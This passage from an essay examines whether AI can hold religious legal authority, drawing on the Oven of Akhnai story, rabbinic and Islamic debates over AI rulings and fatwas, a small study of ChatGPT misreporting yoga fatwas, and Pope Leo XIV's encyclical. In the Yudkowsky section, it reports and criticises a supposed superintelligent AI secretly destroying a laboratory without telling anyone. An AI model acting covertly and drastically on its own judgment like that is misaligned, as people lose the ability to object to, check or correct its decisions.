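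Eliezer offers every argument he can and persuades nobody. He says that if he is right, a carob tree will prove it, and the tree moves a hundred cubits, or nearly fifty metres. The rabbis answer that a tree proves nothing about the law. They say the same when a stream runs backwards. Then the walls of the study hall begin to fall in, until Rabbi Joshua scolds them for interfering in a dispute between scholars. The walls stop falling, out of respect for Joshua, but stay crooked out of respect for Eliezer.

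Finally, Eliezer appeals to heaven. A voice asks why the others are arguing with him, since the law is always as he says. Joshua stands up and quotes Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." Rabbi Jeremiah explains that God gave the Torah at Sinai and wrote in it that judges should follow the majority, so the rabbis pay no attention to a heavenly voice. Years later, Rabbi Nathan meets the prophet Elijah and asks how God reacted. Elijah answers that God smiled and said, "My children have triumphed over Me."

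The rabbis then burn everything Eliezer had declared pure and ban him from their company. His student Akiva offers to tell him, fearing that a tactless messenger would provoke Eliezer into destroying the world. Akiva dresses in black, sits some way off and says that Eliezer's colleagues seem to be keeping their distance. Eliezer weeps, and a third of the world's olives, wheat and barley fails. A wave nearly drowns Rabban Gamaliel, the head of the court that banned him, until Gamaliel tells God that he acted only to stop disputes from multiplying in Israel.

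Eliezer's wife, Imma Shalom, is Gamaliel's sister. She keeps her husband from pleading with God in prayer because she fears that his grief will bring punishment on her brother. One day she mistakes the date, or in another version goes to the door to give bread to a beggar, and then finds him praying. She tells him that he has killed her brother, and a horn sounds from Gamaliel's house to announce the death. She had learned from her family that every gate of heaven may close except the one for people wounded by words.

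### Why being right was not enough

After the voice speaks, nobody in the story suggests that it is a trick or that Eliezer is wrong. Joshua's objection would be the same if the rabbis were certain that God was speaking and that God was right. At its strongest, the principle is that even a source known to be right does not settle the law. Joshua is in effect asking heaven the same question Estlund asks experts, which is what makes them boss.

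Jeremiah rejects the heavenly voice because God has already handed the law over, so proving the voice genuine would not change his ruling. A court that ignored miracles only because a good magician could fake them could start accepting them if someone found a reliable way to spot tricks. If Jeremiah's principle applied to an AI, better evidence of its accuracy would not give it the authority to rule.

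The story is less clear about what the voice is right about. The question about the oven may have a correct answer, which Eliezer knows, while the majority's ruling binds people anyway, as Estlund thinks a jury's mistaken verdict does. Or the majority's vote may make its answer correct, in which case the voice is claiming an authority it no longer has. The story fits the first reading better, because the majority has already rejected Eliezer's view when the voice says the law agrees with him. The first reading is also the one that matters for rule by experts, since on the second there is no correct answer for an expert to know before the vote.

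The rabbis' two quotations are a weak point in their argument. In the full passages on Sefaria, Moses tells the people in Deuteronomy that God's commandment is not too hard for them and that nobody needs to go up to heaven to fetch it, and Exodus warns people not to follow a crowd in doing wrong. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59* says the rabbis took both verses completely out of context. The Karaites, Jews who reject the rabbis' oral law, cite the story as proof that the rabbis seized an authority that belonged to God.

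The rabbis seem to base their right to interpret the Torah on their own interpretation of it, and Cudworth argued that no ruler can create his own authority in this way. A defender could reply that every written law needs an interpreter, and that the heavenly voice did not contradict Rabbi Joshua. God's smile would also support the rabbis, although they are the ones who report it.

### Majority rule, responsibility and cruelty

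Gamaliel's defence of the ban suggests that the story is about keeping a community together. The Romans had destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in the year 70, and later rabbis blamed the disaster on hatred among Jews. If every scholar followed his own rules of purity, families could not eat food from each other's ovens. A vote settles the matter, even if sometimes wrongly. But on this reading human judgment isn't essential, because a heavenly voice or an AI would also settle disputes if everyone agreed to follow it.

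Human judgment matters much more in Daniel Boyarin's reading, which Sefaria quotes. Boyarin says Joshua argues with God from God's own text, in which God gave up an author's right to interpret it. People are then responsible for working out what the law requires, and a voice that supplied every answer would be doing their job for them. This is a stronger objection to an AI judge, but it depends on God having given people that job.

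The scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein, quoted by My Jewish Learning, pays more attention to the ending. The Talmud tells the story during a discussion about hurting people with words. Rubenstein thinks God accepts majority rule, but not as an excuse for causing pain. The rabbis were entitled to outvote Eliezer, but they could have done so without burning his things and driving him away.

### Gil Student on references and rulings

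Software already answers questions of Jewish law. The Israeli company Dicta trained an AI "rabbi" on rabbinic literature, and it replies in the style of a responsum, a rabbi's written answer to a legal question. Student (2025), in *Can AI ever replace a posek?*, thought it did not yet match a competent rabbi. Hecht, a rabbi and software engineer interviewed in Ynetnews' *Kosher cheeseburgers and autonomous cars on Shabbat*, expects AI to issue rulings soon.

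Gil Student, an Orthodox rabbi, set out his main argument in June 2023 in Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?*. He imagines an AI that has mastered every rabbinic text and reasons like a rabbi with perfect recall. Some would say that a posek needs God's help and that God would not help a machine. Student asks why God would not use the machine to help the person who asked the question. Others would compare the AI to a learned gentile, but Student knows of no text that bars a gentile from being a posek, so he looks for a reason why either should be barred.

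Student finds one in the difference between a reference and a ruling. The Talmud forbids a student to rule on a question in front of his teacher. Rabbi Meir of Rothenburg, in the thirteenth century, allowed the student to repeat a ruling he had found in a book, because he would only be passing on information. A ruling is something new. He also cites the Talmud's rule that once a rabbi has forbidden a particular thing, another rabbi may not permit it. Student takes this to mean that when a rabbi rules on a chicken, he gives it a religious status as well as describing the law.

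Rabbi Isaac of Corbeil, another thirteenth-century authority, held that anyone able to issue a ruling has a religious duty to do so when nobody more capable is available. Student concludes that only people who belong to the covenant and keep its commandments can issue rulings. On this view, a qualified Jewish man, woman or even child could be a posek, but a gentile or an AI could not. An AI could still point people to existing rulings and gather sources for a rabbi.

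This would still let an AI answer many everyday questions, because books already answer them. But a reference can be hard to distinguish from a ruling. If a family asks about a new kitchen appliance and the AI applies an old ruling about ovens, somebody has to decide whether the two are alike, and that decision looks like a ruling even if the AI presents it as a quotation.

Student's argument also makes a stronger case that an AI cannot perform a religious duty than that people may not follow its answers. For the second claim, he also needs to show that a ruling changes the status of the chicken. Otherwise, a machine's correct answer about the law would give the family all they needed to know.

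### Cherlow's reservations and Abraham's reply

The Israeli rabbi Yuval Cherlow discussed the same question in a lecture at Bar-Ilan University. He asked about a system fit for the job, leaving aside software that makes mistakes. Michael Abraham, in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings (Column 590)*, reports Cherlow's three reservations and disagrees with all of them.

Cherlow's institutional reservation is that Jewish law limits who may serve as a judge or posek, and a machine does not seem to belong to any permitted group. Tzohar's *Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings* describes a similar position, that an AI's rulings would have no standing in Jewish law however good they were. Abraham replies that such limits apply only to bodies with formal authority, such as the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel. A modern posek has no such authority. People rely on him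 for his expertise and have no duty to obey him. A community may give its local rabbi formal authority, but Abraham says it could give a cattle herder the same authority.

The other two reservations concern the person who asks. Cherlow thinks a posek should fit the ruling to that person, and cites Rabbi Moshe Feinstein's decision to let a guide dog into a synagogue. In Cherlow's view, Feinstein first saw that human need required him to permit it, and only then looked for supporting legal arguments. Abraham answers that an AI may learn to take such needs into account. In any case, he thinks a posek should explain the options and the "price" of each, and leave the choice to the questioner. In a later column, *Man and Machine—May the Lord Save*, Abraham takes the worry more seriously. He accepts that a posek who does not understand a situation from the inside may go wrong, but says this can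 happen to humans too.

Cherlow also thinks people often bring a question to a rabbi because they want a relationship with him. Abraham says such people should go to a rabbi. This seems right, and it gives no reason to forbid an AI from answering someone who only wants to know whether a pan is kosher. Cherlow's point may matter more over time, because if most people stopped bringing their small questions to a rabbi, he would know them less well when they came with a serious one.

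Abraham suggests testing an AI with the same exams that human candidates take to become rabbis. He calls it a phobia to refuse a machine that does better than people, and compares it to the fear of self-driving cars. He mainly criticizes a remark by Rabbi Menashe Klein, which Rabbi Yaakov Ariel had quoted with approval. Klein said it was better to have a Torah scroll checked by a person who made a mistake than by a computer that did not.

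Abraham is persuasive about the scroll. A missing letter is missing no matter who looks, and the point of checking is to find it. But calling a view a phobia does not refute it, because legal systems sometimes require a person. A court may reject a will that nobody witnessed, even if a video proves it is genuine. *AI Paskening Halacha* argues similarly that something presumed forbidden needs a qualified witness before people may treat it as permitted. Abraham would have to show that this rule does not apply.

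A reader of his column, Menachem, gave a better defence of Ariel. He argued that halakha follows human norms, which is why people may breathe air full of germs even if strict logic might forbid it. On this view, reasoning is sound because it seems sound to people, so a machine that disagreed with them would be wrong. Abraham replied that the only issue was whether the machine's answers were correct, but this misses Menachem's point that human judgment decides what counts as correct.

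In *Halakhic Ruling by AI*, another reader asked Abraham whether "it is not in heaven" rules out machine rulings. He answered that the machine imitates human judgment and rules as a person would. That may be a good description of a system trained on rabbis' responsa, but it would not fit a superintelligence that reached conclusions no rabbi would have reached. Abraham's defense would weaken as such a machine surpassed the rabbis.

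Neither Abraham nor Student gives a machine authority over anyone. Abraham would let a machine be a posek because he thinks a posek is only an expert, like a Muslim scholar who gives a nonbinding fatwa. He allows that a Sanhedrin of machines, with power to bind people, might need a separate discussion. Student thinks a posek does more than advise, and he excludes AI from the role.

### A human who answers for the decision

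Rabbi Daniel Nevins was more concerned with who is to blame when a machine kills someone than with who may interpret the law. The law committee of the Conservative movement, a branch of Judaism less strict than Orthodoxy, approved his responsum, Nevins (2019), *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, by 18 votes to 0. Nevins accepts that machines may process information better than people and help them avoid common moral failures, but he argues that only human beings have "the right and the responsibility" to make life-and-death decisions, and that they must supervise AI systems and authorise any lethal action.

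Nevins bases his argument on accountability. In Talmudic law, an agent who commits an offence for someone else is generally responsible for it, unless he was not free to refuse or could not pay the fine. A machine can neither refuse nor pay, so at least part of the responsibility falls on the person who used it. Nevins adds that a machine has no sense of guilt or mortality, and he doesn't count it as a moral agent.

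He applies a similar idea to ritual. According to the Talmud, sending food by elephant or monkey extends the distance people may walk on the Sabbath only if another person is there to receive it. A robot may likewise fetch a prayer book for someone who cannot walk, but it cannot pray on his behalf.

Nevins makes an exception to human control when waiting for a person would itself endanger life. A car about to crash leaves no time for a person to decide what it should do, so he proposes rules for it in advance. It should try to avoid harming anyone and damage property before it injures a person. If a death is unavoidable, it should protect its passengers while doing what it can for any pedestrians. People are still responsible, but they exercise control by writing the rules. He does not extend this exception to weapons, which must not use lethal force against people without human direction,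 though they may shoot down missiles.

Having a human in charge does not guarantee that the human really makes the decisions. If a doctor has to approve 60 treatment decisions an hour, she has one minute for each and will probably accept whatever the AI recommends. She would be to blame for a death without having really made the decision. To satisfy Nevins's rule, she needs enough time and information to reject a recommendation.

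Requiring doctors to approve every dose could also lead to more deaths. Nevins mentions an argument by Yoni Brafman that if machines came to act well more consistently than people, using them might even be a duty. If an AI made two fatal mistakes in every 1,000 cases and a doctor's changes raised that to five, three more patients in every 1,000 would die because of her supervision. It would be hard to tell their families that accountability required those deaths. A hospital could instead make its doctors responsible for choosing the system, checking its results and stopping it when those results got worse.

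### Yudkowsky and Bengio on the story

In December 2025 the journalist Sigal Samuel put the story to the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio, who share the first names of Rabbi Eliezer and Rabbi Joshua. Yudkowsky grew up in the Orthodox Jewish world and knew the story at once. Samuel's *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem* (2025), published in Vox, asks whether people should build an all-knowing AI even if they could make it good.

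Yudkowsky has recently argued that AI is going to kill everyone, but he thinks a safe superintelligence is possible in principle and wants people to build one once they know how. It would follow what he calls coherent extrapolated volition, which means working out what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. When Samuel asked about decisions as serious as dropping a bomb, Yudkowsky was "broadly okay with it" if 80% of humanity would be 80% coherent in wanting it. He suggested that the AI might destroy a dangerous laboratory in North Korea without telling anyone, as a "silent divine intervention" that would spare people from having to decide whether to listen to the AI.

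Samuel worries that such a system would impose the majority's wishes on everyone else for ever, and a minority of one fifth would be about 1.6 billion people. The Talmudic story suggests another objection. Yudkowsky's AI would follow a majority, as Jeremiah says judges should, but it would count votes that nobody had cast. If the voice was right, the rabbis would presumably have agreed with Eliezer had they known everything that heaven knew, but they insisted on counting the opinions they actually held.

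Yudkowsky could fairly reply that stopping a laboratory from making a deadly virus is urgent, unlike settling an argument about an oven. That is a reason to let the AI act in an emergency, but not to let it act in secret. Joshua could answer the voice because he heard it. People who never learned why the laboratory exploded could not object to the AI's decision or notice if it was wrong.

Bengio agreed with his namesake. He said a godlike intelligence "should not be the one deciding for us what we want", because human values come from emotion and compassion as well as reason. He told Samuel that these values are "our truth", not an external one. When she asked about Yudkowsky's proposal, he said, "I'm not willing to let go of that sovereignty."

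The philosopher Ruth Chang gave Samuel a more limited version of this view. Some choices, such as whether to become a nun or a mother, have no best answer, so an AI cannot find one. Chang would want the AI to hand such choices back to people. She also expects people to lose their sense of what matters if machines make most of their decisions. Samuel connects this concern with Hick's idea that God keeps his distance.

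### How far the principle reaches

Joshua and Jeremiah were talking about the Torah. Jeremiah said to ignore the voice because God had given the Torah to Israel, and *AI Paskening Halacha* makes the same argument against rulings by computers. The principle therefore covers a law that its giver handed to people to interpret. Applying it to other decisions is an inference, and that inference is much stronger for some than for others.

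The argument from the Oven of Akhnai does not apply to plain facts, even within Jewish law. Consider a woman with diabetes who asks whether she may eat on Yom Kippur, when Jews fast. Saving life takes priority over the fast, so the answer depends on whether fasting would endanger her. Rabbis can decide how much danger justifies eating, but their majority vote cannot determine what fasting will do to her blood sugar. If an AI predicts that better than her doctor does, her rabbi should listen to the AI, though he would still make the ruling.

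Secular law is closer to the Torah, because a constitution also says who interprets it. Even if an AI knew exactly what members of parliament had meant by a tax law, the court's reading would bind taxpayers until someone lawfully changed it. But a country could amend its constitution to give the court's job to an AI, while Jews who agree with Student could not reassign the job because they believe God chose the interpreters. Outside religious law, then, the principle supports whoever has the job now, but only until people give it to someone or something else.

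Bengio's argument covers decisions about what people want, and it applies even if no one gave them a law. A town that prefers a football pitch to a rose garden has not made a mistake that an AI could correct. But many political decisions also affect people who did not choose them. If the town voted to build the pitch on one family's land without paying for it, the majority's preference would not make that fair.

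The story of the oven includes a limit of this kind. The rabbis could decide by majority that the oven was impure, and God smiled, but when they also agreed to ban Eliezer, Gamaliel died as punishment.

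## God's sovereignty in Islam and machine-made fatwas

In the Oven of Akhnai, Rabbi Joshua tells a heavenly voice that the law is no longer in heaven. In 657 a group of Muslim soldiers took almost the opposite view. They turned against their commander because he had agreed to let humans settle a question they thought God had already answered.

### "Judgment belongs to God alone"

The commander was Ali, Muhammad's cousin and son-in-law. He had become caliph, or leader of the Muslim community, after rebels murdered the previous caliph, Uthman. Mu'awiya, the governor of Syria and a kinsman of Uthman, rejected Ali as caliph and accused him of sheltering the killers. Their armies fought at Siffin. When Mu'awiya was close to losing, his soldiers raised pages of the Quran on their lances to call for negotiations. Some of Ali's most devout men forced him to stop fighting, and the two sides appointed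 arbitrators to settle the dispute by the Quran and the Prophet's example.

Other soldiers objected, citing a verse that requires believers to fight any group that transgresses against another until it submits to God's rule. They thought Mu'awiya was plainly a transgressor, so they saw nothing for arbitrators to decide. Their slogan was "judgment belongs to God alone". Thousands of them left Ali's army, and their opponents called them Kharijites, from the Arabic for "to leave".

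Ali's replies come from the *Nahj al-Balagha*, a collection of speeches attributed to him and compiled more than three centuries after his death. Scholars have long disputed its origins, though Ghassemi Zavieh argues in *Authenticity of Nahj al-Balaghah* that the compiler was probably the Shia scholar al-Sharif al-Radi. In *Sermon 40*, Ali calls the Kharijites' slogan "a true statement to which a false meaning is attributed". He agrees that judgment belongs to God but rejects their conclusion that only God may govern. He says people need a ruler, good or bad, to collect taxes, guard the roads and protect the weak from the strong.

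*Sermon 125* gives a different reason for accepting arbitration. The Quran is a book between two covers and "does not speak", so it needs interpreters, and only people can interpret it.

The Kharijites soon conceded Ali's first point by electing a caliph of their own. Their favourite verse supports his second point. It tells believers first to make peace between the two sides and only then to fight the one that transgresses, but it does not name Mu'awiya. Somebody had to decide that his side was the transgressor, and the Kharijites did so themselves while denying that human beings could.

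The Kharijites had a reasonable worry. A court should not appoint arbitrators to decide whether murder is a crime, and people sometimes ask for more interpretation because they dislike a clear command. But some Kharijites went on to declare Ali and his followers unbelievers, and reportedly killed people who disagreed with them, though most of the surviving accounts were written by their enemies. Ali defeated the Kharijites in 658, and one of them assassinated him in 661.

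Ali also had a stake in how the Quran was interpreted. In the same sermon, he says that an honest arbitration by the Quran would find his own side the most entitled to rule. Both sides claimed to obey God as the perfect sovereign, and each relied on its own reading of the Quran to show that God agreed with it. Even if God's command alone makes an act right, as the Ash'arites held, someone still has to say what God has commanded.

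An appeal to a perfect sovereign therefore gives power to whoever interprets him and protects that interpreter from criticism. Officers can argue with a general who says he thinks the army should attack, but if he says God has ordered the attack, an officer who argues seems to be defying God.

### Maududi's deputies

Abul A'la Maududi, who founded the Jamaat-e-Islami movement in British India in 1941, built a modern theory of the state on God's sovereignty. He held that a sovereign is someone whose will is law and who answers to nobody. Only God fits this description, so no king, parliament or people can be sovereign. He saw human beings as God's deputies, like managers who must run an estate as its owner instructs.

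Maududi thought all Muslims share in this deputyship, so no priesthood or dynasty may claim it. Muslims should choose their ruler and may remove him. An elected assembly may make laws where God has given none, but it may not repeal God's laws even if every voter wants it to. Maududi called this system "theo-democracy".

His subjects have much more protection against a bad ruler than James I allowed, but somebody must still decide which questions God has already answered. If a parliament wants to permit ordinary bank loans, one party may say the Quran's ban on usury covers all interest, so there is nothing to vote on. Another may say it covers only exploitative lending. Whoever settles that dispute determines how much voters can decide. The winning side can also say it is only obeying God.

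### Abou El Fadl on speaking for God

The legal scholar Khaled Abou El Fadl also accepts that God is sovereign, but he draws the opposite conclusion about human power. In *Islam and the Challenge of Democracy* (2003), he argues that nobody can claim to speak with God's finality, because God's knowledge is perfect and every human reading of his law is fallible. A law that a state enforces is therefore the state's law, even if lawmakers took it from scripture.

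Khaled Abou El Fadl's *Speaking in God's Name* (2001) distinguishes authoritative from authoritarian interpretation. Authoritative interpreters earn trust by being honest, diligent, thorough and reasonable, and by admitting the limits of their role. Authoritarian interpreters present one reading as God's settled will, which leaves no room for anyone else's interpretation. For example, a scholar who forbids a loan is being authoritative if she gives her evidence and says that other scholars disagree, but authoritarian if she says only that God forbids it, even if her ruling is correct.

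A reply in *Boston Review* objected that Abou El Fadl still lets religious law limit democracy. This is a fair criticism, because it is hard to see who could enforce those limits if no reading of the law is final. Perry argues in *Popular Sovereignty, Islam, and Democracy* that God's sovereignty rules out democracy only if it means rule by people who claim to be God or his infallible representatives, and that a divine law nobody can change rules it out only if it leaves no room for political decisions.

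Maududi's and Abou El Fadl's arguments extend fairly easily to AI, though neither was discussing machines in these works. On Maududi's theory, a parliament that gave an AI final authority would be giving away something it only holds in trust. Abou El Fadl could accept an AI that set out its evidence and uncertainty, but not one that announced what God wants.

An AI that explains the Quran is itself an interpreter, and the company that trained it has influenced its reading. The AI may seem to need no interpreter of its own because, unlike the book in Ali's sermon, it can answer questions about what it means.

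### The Cairo conference

A fatwa is a non-binding opinion on Islamic law, and a mufti is a scholar qualified to give one. Fazal reports in *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence* that the medieval jurist al-Qarafi compared the mufti to a translator who explains his patron's words to people who do not understand them. A mufti has less power than a judge because the person who asked may reject the answer, but traditional manuals for muftis describe him as an heir of the prophets who signs on God's behalf.

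On 12 and 13 August 2025, delegates from more than 80 countries met in Cairo to discuss how to train muftis in the age of AI. Dar al-Ifta's *Egypt's Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* lists 16 recommendations, some of which, including those on Palestine and climate change, have little to do with AI. (Dar al-Ifta is the Egyptian state's fatwa authority.) The delegates did not call for a ban. They recommended that institutions:

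- develop AI tools and apps that help people find sound fatwas in several languages
- teach future muftis to use AI as well as religious law
- set strict ethical rules for AI, including truthfulness and respect for privacy
- warn the public against taking religious answers from AI apps that nobody has reviewed.

Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, was more worried. In his opening speech, which Fazal quotes, he warned that "algorithmically programmed muftīs" might replace the authority of scholars. He wanted fatwa councils, rather than technology companies, to supervise any AI that gives fatwas. In another paper for the conference, the mufti of Chad listed four dangers: the loss of human context, biased algorithms, reasoning that ignores the purposes of the law, and the loss of religious responsibility.

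Ayyad's predecessor, Shawqi Allam, gave a more definite answer in a paper for the International Fiqh Academy, a body of Muslim jurists that met in Doha. Allam wrote that a mufti may use AI to research a question and its evidence, because this saves everyone time, but that nobody may delegate the fatwa itself to a machine. He argued that a machine cannot understand a particular case on its own, place it in the right category of law, tell whether a fatwa applies to everyone, or judge how time, place and custom affect it.

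### Dar al-Ifta's rulings

Dar al-Ifta has published two rulings on AI that are easy to confuse. The better-known one answered a question about whether people may use tools such as ChatGPT to interpret Quranic verses, according to Aaj News' *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026). Middle East AI News' *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation* reports that the ruling forbids relying on AI "independently or entirely", though headlines described it as a ban. On that wording, a student could presumably use AI to find a passage in a recognised commentary and then read it there.

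Dar al-Ifta objected that AI systems combine material from many sources, some distorted or written by unqualified people, and that no specialist checks the result. ProPakistani's *Fatwa Issued Against Use of AI for Quran Tafseer* (2026) adds that the systems lack "authentic religious training". Ata's *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?* reports Ayyad's statement that interpretation should be left to people with the recognised tools and methods.

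The other ruling, *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, says that Muslims may not rely on AI for a fatwa. It says that AI is permissible in principle and that each use is as lawful as its purpose. It lists the qualities a mufti needs, such as honesty, good conduct and the ability to derive rulings, and says that AI apps sometimes give wrong answers and use no sound method. It also quotes al-Qarafi's warning that a ruling based on custom must change when the custom does.

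### Accuracy and standing

These authorities give four main reasons for requiring a human mufti. They do not separate objections to an AI's accuracy from objections to its standing to issue fatwas. The difference matters because a better AI could overcome only the objections to its accuracy.

| Ground | Claim about accuracy | Claim about standing |
|---|---|---|
| Training under teachers | AI uses poor sources and has no sound method | A ruling must come from a recognised line of scholars |
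| Moral character | A dishonest adviser may mislead people | A mufti must be an upright Muslim with religious duties |
| Knowledge of the asker | AI knows only what the asker types | None |
| Accountability before God | Fear of judgment makes a mufti careful | Whoever speaks for God must answer to God |

The asker's circumstances matter a great deal. If a man asks whether the words he shouted during an argument have divorced his wife, the answer may depend on exactly what he said, what he meant and whether he has said it before. A chatbot that answers without asking about these details could wreck a marriage. But it could ask, and a human mufti who replies by letter may know no more about the man than the chatbot does.

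Training bears on both whether a fatwa can be trusted and whether it is valid. Muslim scholars value the *isnad*, the chain of people who passed on a text or an opinion, partly because it helps them judge whether to trust it. An AI could provide much of this help by quoting only from official collections and naming each source. But Jan (2026), in *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, holds that a machine's fatwa would have no religious validity even if it reached the same conclusion as a qualified scholar's, an objection that better sources would not answer.

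Jurists required muftis to have good character long before machines could issue fatwas. Dar al-Ifta says people cannot rely on a mufti who lacks it, however able a jurist he is. In the eleventh century, according to Fazal, leading jurists thought a mufti must be able to derive rulings independently from the sources. By the mid-thirteenth century, many allowed muftis who only followed an established school, because there were too few independent jurists and the strict rule caused hardship. Ibn Daqiq al-Id, who defended this change, still insisted that the mufti be upright. An AI might have more than the required expertise and still not meet this requirement of character.

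Fazal also discusses a modern mufti, Farhan, who argues that the traditional conditions show that a mufti has to be human. His argument is weaker than it seems, because the jurists who wrote those conditions never considered a machine. They required a mufti to be an adult, for example, to exclude children. A better argument is that they required a mufti to have religious duties of his own, which a machine does not have.

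The clearest argument about who has standing to issue a fatwa concerns accountability. In *Resolving Family Issues*, Ayyad writes that an AI's ability to produce an answer does not give it the authority to issue a fatwa, because it takes on none of the mufti's religious responsibility. He calls a fatwa a trust. A mufti expects to answer to God for a careless ruling, and greater accuracy would not make an AI answerable in this way.

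Dar al-Ifta's ruling relies on both kinds of claim. It says that "no current applications" have a mufti's flexibility, which suggests that Dar al-Ifta might reconsider if they improved. Muftis have changed their minds about technology before. Fazal describes a South Asian scholar who first ruled that using a loudspeaker made a prayer invalid and later allowed it while still discouraging it. But a loudspeaker only carries a person's voice, so accepting it did not require treating a machine as a scholar.

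Fazal complains that today's muftis focus too much on whether an AI's answers are right and too little on why the reasoning should be a human practice at all. This is a little unfair to Ayyad, whose point about responsibility does not depend on errors. But it is a good warning against resting the whole case on today's mistakes. A superintelligence might make none of them, which would leave the muftis with only their claims about standing.

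Like Rabbi Joshua's principle, those claims apply only to religious questions. Ayyad quotes a saying of the Prophet that people know best about their own worldly affairs. An AI that is not qualified to issue a fatwa might still be the best source of advice on where to build a hospital.

### Fourteen fatwas on yoga

Jan tested how accurately ChatGPT reports existing fatwas. He collected 14 online fatwas on yoga from institutions and scholars in countries including Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Some forbid yoga completely because of its Hindu origins, while others allow it as exercise if Muslims leave out the chanting and meditation. In June 2025 he asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, what each institution or scholar had ruled. He used plain questions, asked no follow-ups and marked an answer correct if its conclusion matched the fatwa's.

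ChatGPT got 6 right and 8 wrong, and all 8 errors made the ruling more permissive than Jan judged it to be. It reported that Sheikh Assim al-Hakeem allows yoga, but it linked to a video in which he forbids it and quoted a different scholar with a similar name. For a Zambian institution that forbids yoga, it cited a fatwa about cupping as a fertility treatment. It also said that a Pakistani seminary had issued no fatwa on yoga, although the fatwa was online.

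Three of the eight errors are debatable, going by Jan's own summaries. Dar al-Ifta objects to the word "yoga" but says the physical movements do not in themselves violate Islam. Malaysia's council objects to yoga with Hindu religious elements. The website IslamWeb says yoga without those elements may be permissible but does not recommend it. ChatGPT said all three allow purely physical yoga. If those answers count as right, ChatGPT's score rises to 9 out of 14.

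ChatGPT did much worse with the strictest rulings, correctly reporting only two of the seven fatwas that clearly forbid yoga in every form. It gave some version of "physical yoga is allowed" in 12 of its 14 answers. By Jan's marking, a person who gave that answer every time without reading anything would have scored 4, compared with ChatGPT's 6.

The study is small, covers one topic and asked each question once. Jan asked all the questions in one session, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones if they shared a chat. He also limits his findings to GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The results are still a useful warning about how an AI can fail. When GPT-4o could not find a ruling, it guessed, and its guesses made different authorities sound alike.

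Jan also concludes that systems like ChatGPT can never have a mufti's status. His results cannot show that, because they measure accuracy, and a later model might get all 14 right. He also asked ChatGPT to look up existing fatwas rather than issue a new one, and Allam and Ayyad allow that kind of help. In the Jewish debate over AI as a posek, Student would call such answers references rather than rulings. The study is therefore better evidence against trusting GPT-4o as a research assistant than against a machine mufti.

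### AI as an assistant

Many Muslim authorities want AI's help anyway. Ayyad's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes AI as "an assistant rather than a replacement" that could search legal databases quickly and detect extremist messages. He says a teenager who asks a chatbot a religious question is not necessarily doing anything wrong, as long as she takes serious matters to a qualified person. According to CSIS's *Chat GPMufti*, religious leaders in Iran also call AI one more tool. The United Arab Emirates launched a "Virtual Ifta" service but closed it within two years, as the government turned to business uses of AI.

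This division of labour has a precedent in rulings on organ transplants and cloning, where muftis depend on scientists to explain the facts. Mohammed Ghaly, whom Fazal cites, calls these scientists "co-muftis" because they have begun to influence the rulings as well as supply the facts. An AI assistant could gain influence in the same way. If it chose which ten opinions a mufti read before ruling, it might in effect settle many cases, even though the mufti would still issue the fatwas.

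A mufti needs time to check an AI's drafts, just as a doctor needs time to check an AI's treatment decisions before approving them. Middle East AI News reports that Dar al-Ifta's app FatwaPro issued 3,470 fatwas in 2024, or about ten a day. A small team could review that many properly. A robot at Mecca's Grand Mosque answers visitors' questions from a database and can connect them to senior clerics by video when the database doesn't cover a question. Neither arrangement would work for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users unless most of its answers went out unchecked.

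Supervising these systems also gives the supervisor power. Ayyad wants fatwa councils, not technology companies, to oversee them, and the councils certainly know more about Islamic law. But Dar al-Ifta is a government body, and CSIS reports that Egypt's interest in AI fatwas has worsened an existing quarrel over state interference in clerics' work. If a government approved only one fatwa app, the officials who ran it could decide which of the 14 rulings on yoga its users saw.

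## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI

Egypt's Grand Mufti wanted religious scholars, not technology companies, to supervise any AI that gives fatwas. Pope Leo XIV also worries about the companies in his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), and extends the worry to workplaces, elections and war. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announced the encyclical's release on 25 May 2026. The Pope had signed it ten days earlier, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers in the industrial revolution.

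### Whom an encyclical binds

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches on faith or morals. A description in the P2P Foundation Wiki's *Magnifica Humanitas* calls Leo XIV's encyclical an exercise of the Church's "highest ordinary teaching authority". The Second Vatican Council taught in 1964 that Catholics owe a pope's ordinary teaching "religious submission of mind and will", even though it differs from the rare solemn definitions they regard as infallible. An encyclical is therefore unlike a fatwa, which is not binding.

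Catholics have more freedom to disagree about how to apply a principle than about the principle itself. For instance, Leo wants the rich to pay more in taxes, but a Catholic economist could agree that everyone should benefit from AI and still think a particular tax would do more harm than good.

People outside the Church have no religious duty to accept anything in the encyclical, and no government has to turn it into law. For most of the people AI will affect, Leo's arguments have to succeed on their merits.

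### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo begins with two building projects from the Bible. In Genesis 11, people who share one language start building a city and a tower that would reach the sky, because they want to make a name for themselves. God confuses their speech, and they abandon the work and scatter. In the Book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court goes to Jerusalem to rebuild its ruined walls. He prays and inspects the damage. Then priests, goldsmiths, perfume-makers and families each repair a section, often the one nearest their house.

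According to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026), Babel represents the pursuit of power and self-sufficiency, and Jerusalem prayer and shared work. Leo belongs to a religious order that follows Augustine, who contrasted an earthly city built on domination with the city of God. Leo writes that the choice between them begins "within each one of us".

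The stories of Babel and Nehemiah do not divide neatly into tyranny and consent. Genesis 10 places Babel in King Nimrod's realm, but the story of the tower in the next chapter mentions no king, and the builders seem to have agreed on their plan. Nobody in Jerusalem elected Nehemiah, a governor sent by the Persian emperor, but he listened to complaints. When poor families told him that rich creditors had taken their fields and enslaved their children, he called an assembly and made the creditors give the fields back. Unlike the king Samuel warned Israel about, he also refused the food allowance that earlier governors had taken from the people.

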